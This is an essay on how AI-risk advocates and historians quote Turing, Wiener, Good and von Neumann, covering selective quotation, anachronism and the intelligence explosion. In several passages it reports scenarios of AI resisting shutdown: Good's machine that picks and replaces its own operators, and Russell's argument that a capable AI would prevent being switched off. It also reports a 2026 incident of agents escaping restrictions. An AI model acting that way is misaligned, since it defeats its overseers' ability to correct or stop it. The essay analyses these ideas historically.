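# Quoting Turing, Wiener, Good and von Neumann in the argument over AI risk

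## The four pioneers and the lines quoted from them

Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and John von Neumann were mathematicians who helped found computing and related sciences in the mid-twentieth century. Between the 1940s and the mid-1960s, each also made a remark about technology outrunning the people who build it. Books, speeches and campaign pages on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) now quote these remarks, often as a sentence or two attributed to a famous name.

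The people who quote the four pioneers are mostly advocates, who argue in public that the danger deserves serious attention or action. They use the names to answer a common dismissal, that the worry comes out of science fiction. Some historians reply that the advocates take the lines out of context or read them through present concerns. Allan Jones, who studies early broadcasts about computers, cautions more generally in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (2016) that later commentators have sometimes read present-day attitudes into the first accounts of a new technology. Skeptics, who hold that the danger is unfounded, remote or a distraction, also quote pioneers, above all Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program. The quarrel matters because a respected name can lead people to take a drastic proposal seriously, such as a halt to the development of stronger systems, before they have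 looked at the argument for it. Using a name in this way is a legitimacy claim, which can show at best that a view deserves a hearing, not that it is true.

### The men and their sentences

Turing (1912–1954) has perhaps the best claim of the four to have founded the field. His 1936 paper defined computation using an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine, given the right instructions, can do the work of any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* ranks that paper as the founding work of modern computer science. During the Second World War he became the leading scientist in the British effort to break the German Enigma cipher. Afterwards he designed a computer for the National Physical Laboratory, moved to Manchester University in 1948, and in 1950 published "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he proposed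 judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a human in typed conversation. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 1951 for his 1936 work. But his war work was still secret, and few people had noticed how advanced his ideas about computers were, so much of his present fame came after the sentence that advocates quote.

In that sentence Turing concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Writers often attribute it to a BBC broadcast of 1951, which readers may confuse with *Can digital computers think?*, Turing's talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May of that year. The sentence comes from *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, which the archive of King's College, Cambridge, catalogues as a lecture to the "'51 Society" at Manchester, "c. 1951". The Society was itself a radio program. Coles and Smith (2006), in *The Fifty-One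 Society*, describe how the BBC's North Region made it in Manchester: a guest speaker opened a discussion among invited members, and the BBC recorded, edited and transmitted the result, starting on 1 November 1951. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, introduces the lecture as a radio talk, and Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, also counts it as a broadcast. But Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, counts only two Turing broadcasts, in May 1951 and January 1952, both on the Third Programme. Since the Society existed to make programs, a broadcast seems likelier than not, but a careful writer can only call it "a talk of about 1951".

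Wiener (1894–1964) was professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his 1948 book, he gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, in which a system acts, senses the result and corrects itself, as a person does when reaching for a cup. Wiener approached machine intelligence as a problem of control, and he asked whether the people in charge of a machine could still correct it in time. The line quoted from him is in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* on 6 May 1960. He wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The article grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago on 27 December 1959, at a meeting of the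 American Association for the Advancement of Science, before its committee on science and human welfare. He could already cite a working example, IBM's checkers machines, which adjusted their play by studying the record of past games. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of working and training they could clearly beat the person who had programmed them.

Good (1916–2009) is the least famous of the four outside his own subjects. A British statistician, he worked as a cryptologist with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center, and later became a leading defender of Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. His line comes from "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", published in 1965 in the annual *Advances in Computers*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses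 any human being in every intellectual activity. The first one, Good wrote, would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote the line sometimes omit this proviso. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, includes it on its *Quotes* page. The idea is older than the 1965 wording. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by the LessWrong contributor lukeprog (2012), traces it to a paper that Good wrote in 1959.

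Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian-born mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics and on the American atomic bomb, and he founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. His 1945 report on a planned machine called EDVAC is the best-known early description of a computer that keeps its instructions and data in the same memory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Martin Davis has argued that von Neumann owed the basic insight to his knowledge of Turing's pre-war logic. Von Neumann's 1948 and 1949 lectures on automata, which lukeprog excerpts, are more relevant here. He proposed in them that complexity has a threshold. A machine below it can build only machines simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build machines more complex than itself.

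The remark that advocates most often attribute to von Neumann comes from a 1958 memorial article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, published the year after von Neumann's death. It is not in those lectures or in anything von Neumann is known to have written. Ulam described a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and the wording is his summary of it.

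### AI risk and the intelligence explosion

AI risk means the possibility that highly capable AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. This could happen without the AI hating anyone. Suppose people give a system a goal that differs slightly from what they want. While the system is weak, they notice the error and correct it. If the system can act faster than they can follow, or can foresee and work around their attempts to switch it off, the correction may come too late or fail, and the harm then grows with the system's abilities. Lost jobs, surveillance and unfair automated decisions are also harms of AI, and more pressing ones for many people, but the term excludes them because they can happen while humans remain fully in charge.

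"Intelligence explosion" is Good's name for one way machines might become so capable. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work can design a better successor than they could. That successor is a better designer still, and the process repeats. In an invented example, the first machine needs two years to design one that works twice as fast, the second needs one year to double the speed again, the third needs six months, and so on. Any number of generations would fit within four years.

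The phrase "for the same step" contains the crucial assumption. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designers' ability, each improvement takes longer than the last. Progress also slows if every new design has to wait for a factory or a long experiment, which quick thinking does little to speed up. Good's argument holds only if the gains outpace these obstacles.

An intelligence explosion could in principle end well, with the machines under control and very useful, as Good's proviso describes. Control could also fail without an explosion. Wiener argued that machines no more intelligent than humans can still carry out a task faster than people can follow, so that nobody understands what went wrong until the task is finished. It is therefore a mistake to cite him in support of runaway self-improvement. Turing's sentence is about control, but the growth he described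 just before it comes from machines talking to one another and sharpening their wits. Ulam's summary concerns technology in general. The four lines do not quite state one thesis, though they appear to when quoted together.

### Five claims that a quotation may carry

When somebody quotes a pioneer on AI risk, the quotation may have to support any of these claims:

- he said it;
- he meant it seriously;
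- he thought it likely;
- he wanted something done about it;
- his field agreed with him.

Attributing a line to someone requires a text and a date, and the kind of evidence differs among the four men. Wiener and Good published their lines under their own names. Turing's line survives in typescripts, and a journal later printed *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* posthumously in a feature for documents that were hard to obtain. The only source for von Neumann's line is Ulam's memory.

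Seriousness is harder to establish, because it depends on tone and occasion. Gonçalves reports that biographers, historians and philosophers disagree about whether Turing was joking. How likely a pioneer thought an outcome was often depends on a short qualifier that shortened quotations leave out. Turing, for instance, reached his conclusion after asking his audience to assume, "for the sake of argument", that intelligent machines were possible.

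The natural evidence that a pioneer wanted something done is a proposal, which he could make without a confident forecast. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reproduces, Good argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that an association ought to start studying them. A person can also expect an event and propose nothing. A pioneer's words can be evidence of agreement in the field only where he reports what his colleagues think.

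Readers move from the first claim on this list to the last without noticing, as Turing's line shows. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* places the sentence in "a talk in 1951" and gives no other context. PauseAI gives no date or occasion, and captions Turing "Father of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence". A reader of the PauseAI page sees the name and accepts that he said it. Because the supposition is missing, he seems to have meant the line as it stands, and "have to expect" sounds like a forecast. Because the page belongs to a campaign for a halt, he seems to support one. And if the father of the field thought so, presumably the field did too. The page has given the reader only a correct attribution. The other four claims came from the caption, the material around the quotation and the reader's own trust.

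Turing's own words are evidence against the last of them. In his May broadcast he told listeners that most scientists probably regarded talk of "mechanical brains" as "a mere newspaper stunt", though he did not. Proudfoot's article in IEEE Spectrum describes him as almost a lone voice on the side of the machines. The dispute then was over whether a computer could ever think, not whether computers would take over, but a colleague who denied that they could think had little reason to agree with Turing that they would take over. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, sets out the range of opinion within a single radio series. The speakers kept returning to a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician, that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Turing rejected the usual reading of it. Max Newman, his former teacher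 and by then his colleague at Manchester, thought that it needed "to be received with some reserve". Douglas Hartree, professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, accepted it, and ten days before Turing's talk he had told listeners to the same network that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

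## The advocates' case: the field's founders saw the danger first

The advocates' case rests on a few people who understood computers as well as anyone alive, asked where the machines might lead, and saw a danger, whether or not Hartree or Newman agreed with Turing. In its strongest form, the case is that the worry arose inside computing, when the pioneers thought about what machines could do in principle, decades before any AI company had a product to promote or any institute had a grant to win. Anyone who calls the worry a recent fad, or something out of the cinema, therefore has the history wrong, the advocates argue. They add that nobody has yet shown how to meet Wiener's 1960 demand that the purpose in a machine too fast to interrupt be the one its owners really want.

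An advocate can believe all of this and still think the danger is small. The case is mostly an argument that the concern is legitimate, and it makes most sense as a reply to the dismissals advocates faced when they began to use it.

### The charge that only outsiders worried

Scott Alexander, a blogger who became interested in AI risk around 2007, described hearing those dismissals himself in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). He recalled that people first told him to come back when anyone believed it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that they were concerned, people replied instead that some academics and businesspeople might believe it, but never the real experts. Alexander was a partisan, and he compressed eight years into two lines of imagined dialogue, but he also quoted articles that made the second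 objection. *Popular Science* had contrasted Musk with "genuine A.I. researchers", who were not worried. Fusion.net had set Musk and Hawking against Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and Baidu.

Advocates could cite Hawking to answer the charge that only crackpots worried about AI, but not the charge that no expert did, because he was a physicist. They can cite Turing against both charges because he was one of the field's founders.

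Alexander replied with a list limited to prestigious researchers in AI and machine learning who had made several strong statements about extreme risk or a near-term singularity. Ten were alive at the time, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Their views differed a good deal. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs, while David McAllester, who chaired a panel on the long-term control of AI, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe. Alexander listed Turing and Good last, as men who "need no introduction".

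The ten living researchers were enough to refute the claim that no real expert worried. But Alexander had also written that AI researchers were instrumental in raising the issue "from the very beginning", and only Turing and Good support that date, since none of the others was working in the field in 1951. They are weaker evidence that researchers were "instrumental", because someone can raise an issue early without anyone taking it up, and Alexander offered no evidence that later researchers had learned the worry from either of them.

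He quoted Turing at greater length than most. His extract starts with the supposition that thinking machines are possible and keeps the remark about intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, so a reader can see that Turing was reasoning from an assumption and perhaps enjoying himself. But he gave the source as a paper called "Can Digital Machines Think?", which is not the title of either the lecture or the May broadcast. His extract from Good stops at "the last invention that man need ever make", just before the proviso about docility. That weakens Alexander's own case, because the proviso is the only part of the sentence about control, and without it Good could seem to be celebrating the invention.

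A year earlier, the scientists Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) had answered the charge of science fiction directly in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, published in the *Independent* while a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine was in cinemas. They conceded that the film made it tempting to dismiss the idea as "mere science fiction", but said that doing so might be the worst mistake in history. They argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. In the next sentence, they wrote that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design, "as Irving Good realised in 1965". By citing Good, they gave the idea a scientific origin half a century older than the film. By writing "realised", they also treated it as true, although Good had called his own paper "Speculations".

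The same article shows why an advocate might want to quote someone who wrote before the present institutions existed. Its four authors complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and the first institute they named was Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Moss (2014), announcing the article on a Cambridge University website, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on that center's advisory board. A suspicious reader could say that people who advise an institute for studying a danger have a reason to find the danger serious. That suspicion doesn't apply to Good, who wrote in 1965, but it can still apply to the people who chose to quote him.

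### The insider's credential

Some skeptics went further and attributed the worry to ignorance. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared it to the fear of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that when people do not know what a technology will do to them, "our fearful minds fill in the details". Russell (2019) answered this charge in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*. He wrote that Hawking was no stranger to scientific reasoning and that Musk had supervised AI projects. He added that it would be even less plausible to call Gates, Good, Turing, Wiener or Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, unqualified to discuss the subject.

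This is the soundest use that advocates make of the pioneers. If someone attributes a worry to ignorance, a few well-informed people who had it are enough to refute that explanation, even if they were wrong. Whether their authority is also evidence for the worry is a separate question. The reply assumes that "raised concerns" fairly describes all five, which is disputed in Turing's case.

Being qualified to discuss computers in 1951 is also not the same as knowing how advanced AI would behave. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, take AI risk seriously, yet they call most thought about human-level AI before the turn of the millennium "extremely speculative". As an example, they quote Turing's admission in his 1950 paper that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. He was discussing whether machines could think, not whether they would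 take over. But the admission also applies to his lecture of about 1951, because its conclusion depends on the assumption that machines could think.

Russell quoted Turing a second time in the same article, but this quotation does not quite support his point. He wrote that AI researchers often told him "we can always just switch it off", and that Turing had raised this possibility himself without putting much faith in it. He then quoted the May 1951 broadcast, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The switch works in this passage, and the argument that it would fail is Russell's. He reasoned that a machine will fail at almost any objective if somebody turns it off, so a sufficiently intelligent one would foresee the attempt and prevent it, even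 if it had no wish to live.

The pioneer who did make an argument of that kind was Good. In the 1970 paper that lukeprog excerpts, he wrote that standing ready to cut the power was "not as simple as that". The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. This quotation suits Russell's purpose much better than Turing's, which he may have chosen because Turing is better known.

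Good's name seems not to be well known enough on its own, so advocates introduce him through Turing. Alexander introduced him in the same entry as Turing and recalled their work at Bletchley Park. PauseAI captions him "Cryptologist at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a public subject, introduced him to Russian readers in Esquire Russia's *Разумное, скорбное, вечное* as a mathematician who had worked on German ciphers in Turing's team. These descriptions are accurate, but wartime codebreaking is not what qualified Good to write about machines that design machines, and readers learn less from them about his own work than about the people he worked with.

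Some warnings about the danger of AI come with a personal connection to Turing. Information Age used the phrase "Alan Turing's nephew" in its headline about a talk by Sir Dermot Turing, who has a doctorate in genetics and is a trustee of the Turing Trust. He argued that AI posed no such danger while it consisted of separate systems, one for recognizing faces and another for driving a car. But he said somebody might soon find an algorithm that joined them, and people could not switch off software that could spread itself across a network. Pemberton (2025), in *How AI will kill us*, a talk given 75 years after Turing's 1950 paper, begins with his own connection. Turing taught Richard Grimsdale, who built the first transistorized computer, and Grimsdale taught Pemberton, who therefore calls himself "a grand-tutee of Turing", presumably lightly. The connection doesn't strengthen either man's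 argument, but their audiences know Turing's name.

A living professor can have the same effect. Alexander wrote in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) that *Human Compatible* "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird". He could imagine his mother nodding along, because a famous professor had written it and surely knew his stuff. Bostrom, by contrast, had gone out on "a very shaky limb". This is one reader's impression, and it owes something to Russell's easy style. Still, it describes well how a claim to legitimacy can get a reader to stop asking whether the subject is respectable and start reading.

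### Establishing who said it first

Other advocates quote the pioneers to show where an idea came from and how old it is. The most thorough example is a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) compiled while he was running the Singularity Institute, a small organization that worked on AI risk. He wrote that the ideas had not appeared all at once "in the minds of a Few Great Men", but had changed as they passed from one mind to another over many decades. His first entry is for Samuel Butler, the English novelist, who argued in 1863 that machines would become the dominant species and urged people to destroy every one of them. The next is Karel Čapek's play about robots that exterminate humanity, followed by a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which machines built to protect people interfere with every part of their lives. Von Neumann, Turing and Good appear only after these.

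The timeline also contains better evidence for the advocates than the lines they usually quote. In 1949 von Neumann said that above his threshold of complexity the building of automata by automata could become "explosive", which Muehlhauser judged very close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good's 1959 paper describes both the explosion and the danger. He wrote that once a machine could design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology, and the result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". The important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Alexander, Bostrom and PauseAI instead quote Good's 1965 paper, which only implies the threat.

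Wei Dai, one of the readers of Muehlhauser's history, doubted that knowing who first had an idea would help anyone decide what to do next. Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reached such conclusions independently. Vladimir Nesov suggested a simpler use, which was to show casual readers that publications on the subject went back many decades. Most later quotation has served the purpose Nesov suggested. Two or three famous names are enough for that, so writers tend to leave out Butler and Williamson.

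Advocates do not always credit the field's founders with seeing the danger first. In *TASRA*, a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023) covered the history in one paragraph and began with fiction. They wrote that Butler and Čapek recognized the risk and that computer scientists such as Turing and Wiener warned of it later, with Good adding the threat of rapid self-improvement. Nine years earlier, Russell had co-signed an article that distinguished the danger from science fiction. The two positions are compatible, since a novelist can be the first to notice something real. An advocate who accepts the 2023 account can't claim that the worry began in computing, but can still answer a skeptic who thinks only novelists ever held it by pointing out that people in computing came to share it.

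The paragraph is so short that each man gets only a few words. Critch and Russell say that Turing expressed warnings, as though nobody disputed it. They use the vocabulary of present research to explain Wiener's point about purposes as one about aligning machines with human preferences. Scholars often write this way about predecessors, but a reader who has seen only this paragraph will think the three men were working on one problem.

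The same history now appears in official documents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, traces concerns about loss of control to the earliest days of computer science and names Turing, Good and Wiener. The passage does not cover how likely any of them thought the outcome was, or what they wanted done. It then distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on machines without checking them, from active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control. Because the three names come before this distinction, a reader cannot tell which kind each man had in mind. Good's machine that picks its own operators is an example of the active kind, while Wiener's machine that merely runs too fast for anyone to follow fits neither description well.

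### A problem still unsolved

The remaining use of the pioneers, in a reply to Etzioni, is the most ambitious because it concerns the danger itself and not the reputation of people who fear it. In 2016 Etzioni had surveyed AI researchers and concluded that few of those "who should really know" thought AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that he had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether AI was a threat. About two-thirds (67.5 percent) had answered that it would take more than 25 years, which Etzioni counted as beyond the foreseeable horizon and therefore as no threat. Russell himself had given that answer. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI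 would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

Dafoe and Russell cited the pioneers to separate the claim that the danger is real from the claim that it is near, which Etzioni had conflated. They wrote that Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky had all pointed to the risks, and that to their knowledge none had ever called superintelligent AI imminent. In this argument, the pioneers serve as evidence that a person can take a distant danger seriously without being confused. Good's 1970 call for an association partly supports them, since it did not depend on superintelligent AI arriving soon, though his hope that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980 suggests some urgency.

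In closing, they argued that the risk comes from machines more intelligent than the people who set their objectives, not from malice. They wrote that Wiener had stated this problem clearly in 1960, "and we still have not solved it".

The age of a quotation usually only adds dignity to a claim of legitimacy, but here it is part of the argument. If a problem was stated 56 years ago and is still open, it is probably hard, and people should not count on solving it at the last minute. Wiener's words can show when the problem was stated, but researchers in 2016 had to judge whether it was still open.

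A problem's age is also weaker evidence of its difficulty than it seems. A problem can stay unsolved because it is too hard for those who try it or because hardly anyone tries. According to Russell and his co-authors in the *Independent*, little serious research was going on even in 2014. Fifty-six years of neglect are much weaker evidence of difficulty than 56 years of effort would be, though they may support Dafoe and Russell's demand for more people to work on the problem. In his published response, Etzioni apologized for a personal remark about Bostrom that he had quoted and listed three points of agreement, but he did not address Wiener.

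### The campaign page and the living witness

In 2015 Alexander agreed "whole-heartedly" with the skeptics that anyone who demanded bans on AI research was an idiot, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed too. Advocates were then quoting the pioneers to support a request for research. PauseAI now uses the same sentence of Turing's to support a much larger demand. In March 2026 its home page called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The page features five people below that demand. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies present AI, says that it might be sensible to stop developing these systems. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, says that banning the most powerful autonomous ones would be a good start. Hawking, Russell and Turing appear between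 them, and the caption calls Turing "Inventor of the modern computer".

PauseAI's home page quotes Turing as saying "... we should have to expect the machines to take control". It omits the start of his sentence, "At some stage therefore", which left the date open and showed that he was drawing a conclusion from what came before. PauseAI gives the preceding sentences on a separate page of quotations. Russell's line, printed directly below Turing's on the home page, keeps its condition that we will lose control *if* we pursue our current approach. As a result, Russell appears to be reasoning, while Turing appears to be prophesying. The home page also places Turing among people who want governments to act on AI, though his sentence doesn't call for that and he died before the field was named artificial intelligence.

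Living witnesses also have the advantage that they can change their minds in public. AI Impacts, a research project that collects experts' statements on AI risk, includes one in which Bengio called the scenarios of runaway self-improvement "not realistic" and incompatible with how people then built AI. PauseAI's home page now quotes him. A reader who sees both statements, with their dates, learns that a leading researcher moved from one side toward the other. Readers can't learn how Turing would have responded to modern AI. AI Impacts warns that its collection probably has a strong selection bias, both in the people quoted and in the words chosen, and this warning applies even more to a page put together by a campaign.

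Advocates now cite Hinton and Bengio for much of what they cited the pioneers for in 2015. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He wrote that the scientists who warn of extinction are "neither outsiders nor doom mongers". Advocates had given that answer before, but Browne supported it with Hinton and Bengio and mentioned no pioneer. The campaign group ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* page collects remarks by people such as Musk, each with a month and a link to its source. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligent systems. According to UnHerd (2026), he relied on the claim that the heads of AI companies put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 25 percent. Advocates who can cite the people now building the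 systems have less need to quote Turing from 1951 to show that insiders worry.

Living witnesses cannot show that the worry is old, however, so writers still turn to Turing for that. In the summer of 2026 AI agents from OpenAI escaped their restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dnews' *Οδύσσεια 2026* (2026), a Greek newspaper column about the attack, opens with Turing and calls some of his predictions chillingly ominous. It quotes him at unusual length and includes his remark that the machines would be in no danger of dying, which Alexander and PauseAI leave out of their extracts. It wrongly places the words in his 1948 report to the National Physical Laboratory, when they date from 1951 and were meant for a different audience. The column presents the lines as a prophecy that events have started to fulfil. But Turing was describing machines that had outstripped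 human thought altogether, and software can break out of its restrictions and attack a company without having done that.

### Whether the names persuade anyone

All these writers seem to assume that a famous name makes a reader more willing to listen. Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), on Slate Star Codex, comes close to testing this. About three thousand of his readers took part, each reading one of five essays assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI risk was serious, and the fifth, the control, was about whether the universe is a simulation. About half the participants rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10 before reading, and all participants rated it afterwards.

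He reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* that concern rose by about half a point on average. Readers of the four essays on AI risk ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the control, but the differences among the four were not significant. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. The sample was unusual because 60 percent said they already knew the debate at least fairly well, and the participants were readers of a blogger who had made his opinion on it known. One of them suggested that part of the change might be politeness toward a writer they liked.

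The experiment cannot show what the names contributed. Alexander hid who had written each essay so that people would judge the content, and only about a tenth of readers were fairly sure whose essay they had. But he left in the names of the authorities the essays cited. One of the four essays was a draft of his own *Superintelligence FAQ*, whose published version mixes its arguments with alarmed remarks by Hawking, Gates, Musk and Russell. Another, by Lyle Cantor, had the names of Russell and Bostrom in its title. The essays also differed in length, style and argument, so even a clear winner would not have shown whether the citations had helped. Testing that would require giving two groups the same essay, with the problem of purposes credited to Wiener in one version and to no one in the other.

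The answer is hard to guess, because two readers who commented under the results reacted to Cantor's essay in opposite ways. One disliked it because it felt "too much like an argument from authority". She wrote that any field has enough important people that an outsider cannot tell whether a writer has picked the convenient ones, and she trusted such an essay less than one that simply set out the reasoning. The other thought the essay's greatest advantage was that it sounded "mainstream", which would probably reassure people about its ideas.

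## The historians' case: selection and anachronism

The reader who distrusted Cantor's essay suspected that Cantor might have picked important people who happened to agree with him. Historians suspect advocates of choosing pioneers, and quotations from them, in the same way. They accuse advocates of presenting Turing, Wiener, Good and von Neumann as forerunners of a movement none of them had heard of. Once a man is treated as a forerunner, the critics say, readers stop asking what question he was answering and for whom.

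The charge covers two faults. Selective quotation means choosing or cutting words so that the reader misjudges what the author believed. Anachronism means reading a later idea or debate into a text whose author was addressing something else. Restoring the missing sentences corrects selective quotation, but a writer can quote a whole page of Turing and still commit an anachronism, as the Greek columnist who read him as a prophet nearly did.

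### How a historian makes a forerunner

The standard criticisms of anachronism come from scholars writing about the Reformation, political thought and biology. None had computers in mind, so using their work against the advocates extends it to a new subject.

The oldest argument is an attack on "Whig history", named after the English party that had championed Parliament and the Protestant succession. Whig historians told England's past as the steady growth of liberty toward their own day. Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, objected that such a historian "studies the past with reference to the present". The Whig historian sorts people into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, then looks for likenesses to his own time and finds "anticipations" of it. He leaves out whatever has no bearing on the present, so the result seems to confirm the scheme he began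 with. Butterfield wrote that one can use "a hundred quotations torn from their context" to prove that Luther foreshadowed the modern world. The historian draws a line from Luther to modern liberty, forgets that he drew it himself, and comes to believe that it shows cause and effect.

Someone writing a Whig history of the machine warnings might say, "Turing saw the danger in 1951, Good explained it in 1965, and researchers are at last acting on it." Someone could defend each clause separately, but together they imply that Good and then later researchers inherited the same piece of knowledge and added to it. Showing that would require evidence about who read whom.

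The label "Whig" fits advocates imperfectly, since they fear where history is going and the Whigs were pleased with it, but a story of decline can sort people by present standards just as well as a story of progress can. A better reason to be cautious with the word is that it is loose. Jardine (2003) notes that historians already had "anachronistic" for such failings and resisted Butterfield's much wider use of "Whig". Butterfield also cited none of the Whig historians he criticized, as the president's column of the American Historical Association (2012) pointed out. A critic who accuses "advocates" of taking lines out of context without giving an example repeats Butterfield's mistake.

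Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, described the problem more precisely in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969). He identified several "mythologies" that scholars create when they expect old texts to address modern topics. In the mythology of doctrines, the scholar turns a few scattered remarks into a theory. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators argued over whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine is about protecting political freedom, and it drew on a later account, unknown to Marsilius, of how the Roman Republic became an empire. Marsilius took his remarks from Aristotle, and they did not concern political freedom.

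The equivalent for machines would be to write that "Turing's theory of AI takeover holds that machines will seize control once they can talk to one another." That makes a theory out of a few sentences in a talk. Skinner also warned against attributing a view to someone because of a chance similarity in terminology, and the word "control" is clearly easy to misread in this way. In cybernetics a thermostat controls a furnace, whereas in the argument about AI risk, control means people's power to stop or correct a machine. Wiener wrote about both, so a reader has to check which one a passage concerns.

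Prolepsis is the description of an event in terms of what came after it, as when people call Magna Carta the source of their constitutional liberties. In what Skinner calls the mythology of prolepsis, a scholar confuses the significance a text has since acquired with what its author meant by it. The sentence "In 1951 Turing opened the debate on AI safety" is an example. The debate may, in a loose sense, have begun there, but Turing could not have been trying to open it, because he had no such debate in mind and could not have described his talk that way. The sentence combines the two claims, and readers come away thinking that he was promoting a cause.

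Skinner's remedy was to ask what an author could have intended to communicate, given when he wrote and for whom. This includes the author's tone. Skinner pointed out that a classic text may contain jokes that contemporaries would have recognized at once, and scholars disagree about whether Turing was joking in his lecture. Skinner also argued that authors should not be blamed for failing to do what they never attempted, since "Failing presupposes trying". By the same rule, skeptics cannot infer from a computer scientist's silence in 1955 that he had considered AI risk and dismissed it.

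Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who wrote on the history of biology and medicine, criticized the very idea of a precursor. As Moro Abadía (2009) explains in *Presentación*, he called the search for precursors of modern scientific thinking a "virus". In his essay "L'objet de l'histoire des sciences", Canguilhem described a precursor as a thinker whom the historian believes he can move from one cultural setting to another. Saying that a precursor went part of the way along a road that somebody else later finished assumes that both were on the same road. "Good went halfway down the road that Bostrom finished" has this fault, since Good's 1965 paper was largely about how to build an ultraintelligent machine, and Bostrom's book did not continue that work.

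### The world the pioneers were addressing

Applying Skinner's question to the four men means finding out what worried their audiences between the 1940s and the 1960s, and intelligent machines were seldom the main worry.

People who worried about dangerous technology in the 1950s usually had the atomic bomb in mind. The United States had used two in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Von Neumann and Ulam had both worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, so when they talked about technology bringing human affairs "as we know them" to an end, they were at least as likely to be thinking of the bomb as of the computer. Ulam's summary mentions neither, so this is a guess about the conversation, though a reasonable one about his readers in 1958.

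Wiener spent part of the war working on how to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived. In 1947 the *Atlantic Monthly* published his refusal to send a copy of that work to an engineer at a company developing guided missiles. His 1960 article in *Science* came out of the same concern. One of its examples is a machine that learns strategy from war games and might win on points while sacrificing national survival. A reader in 1960 could have understood a machine too fast to interrupt as part of a system for launching missiles.

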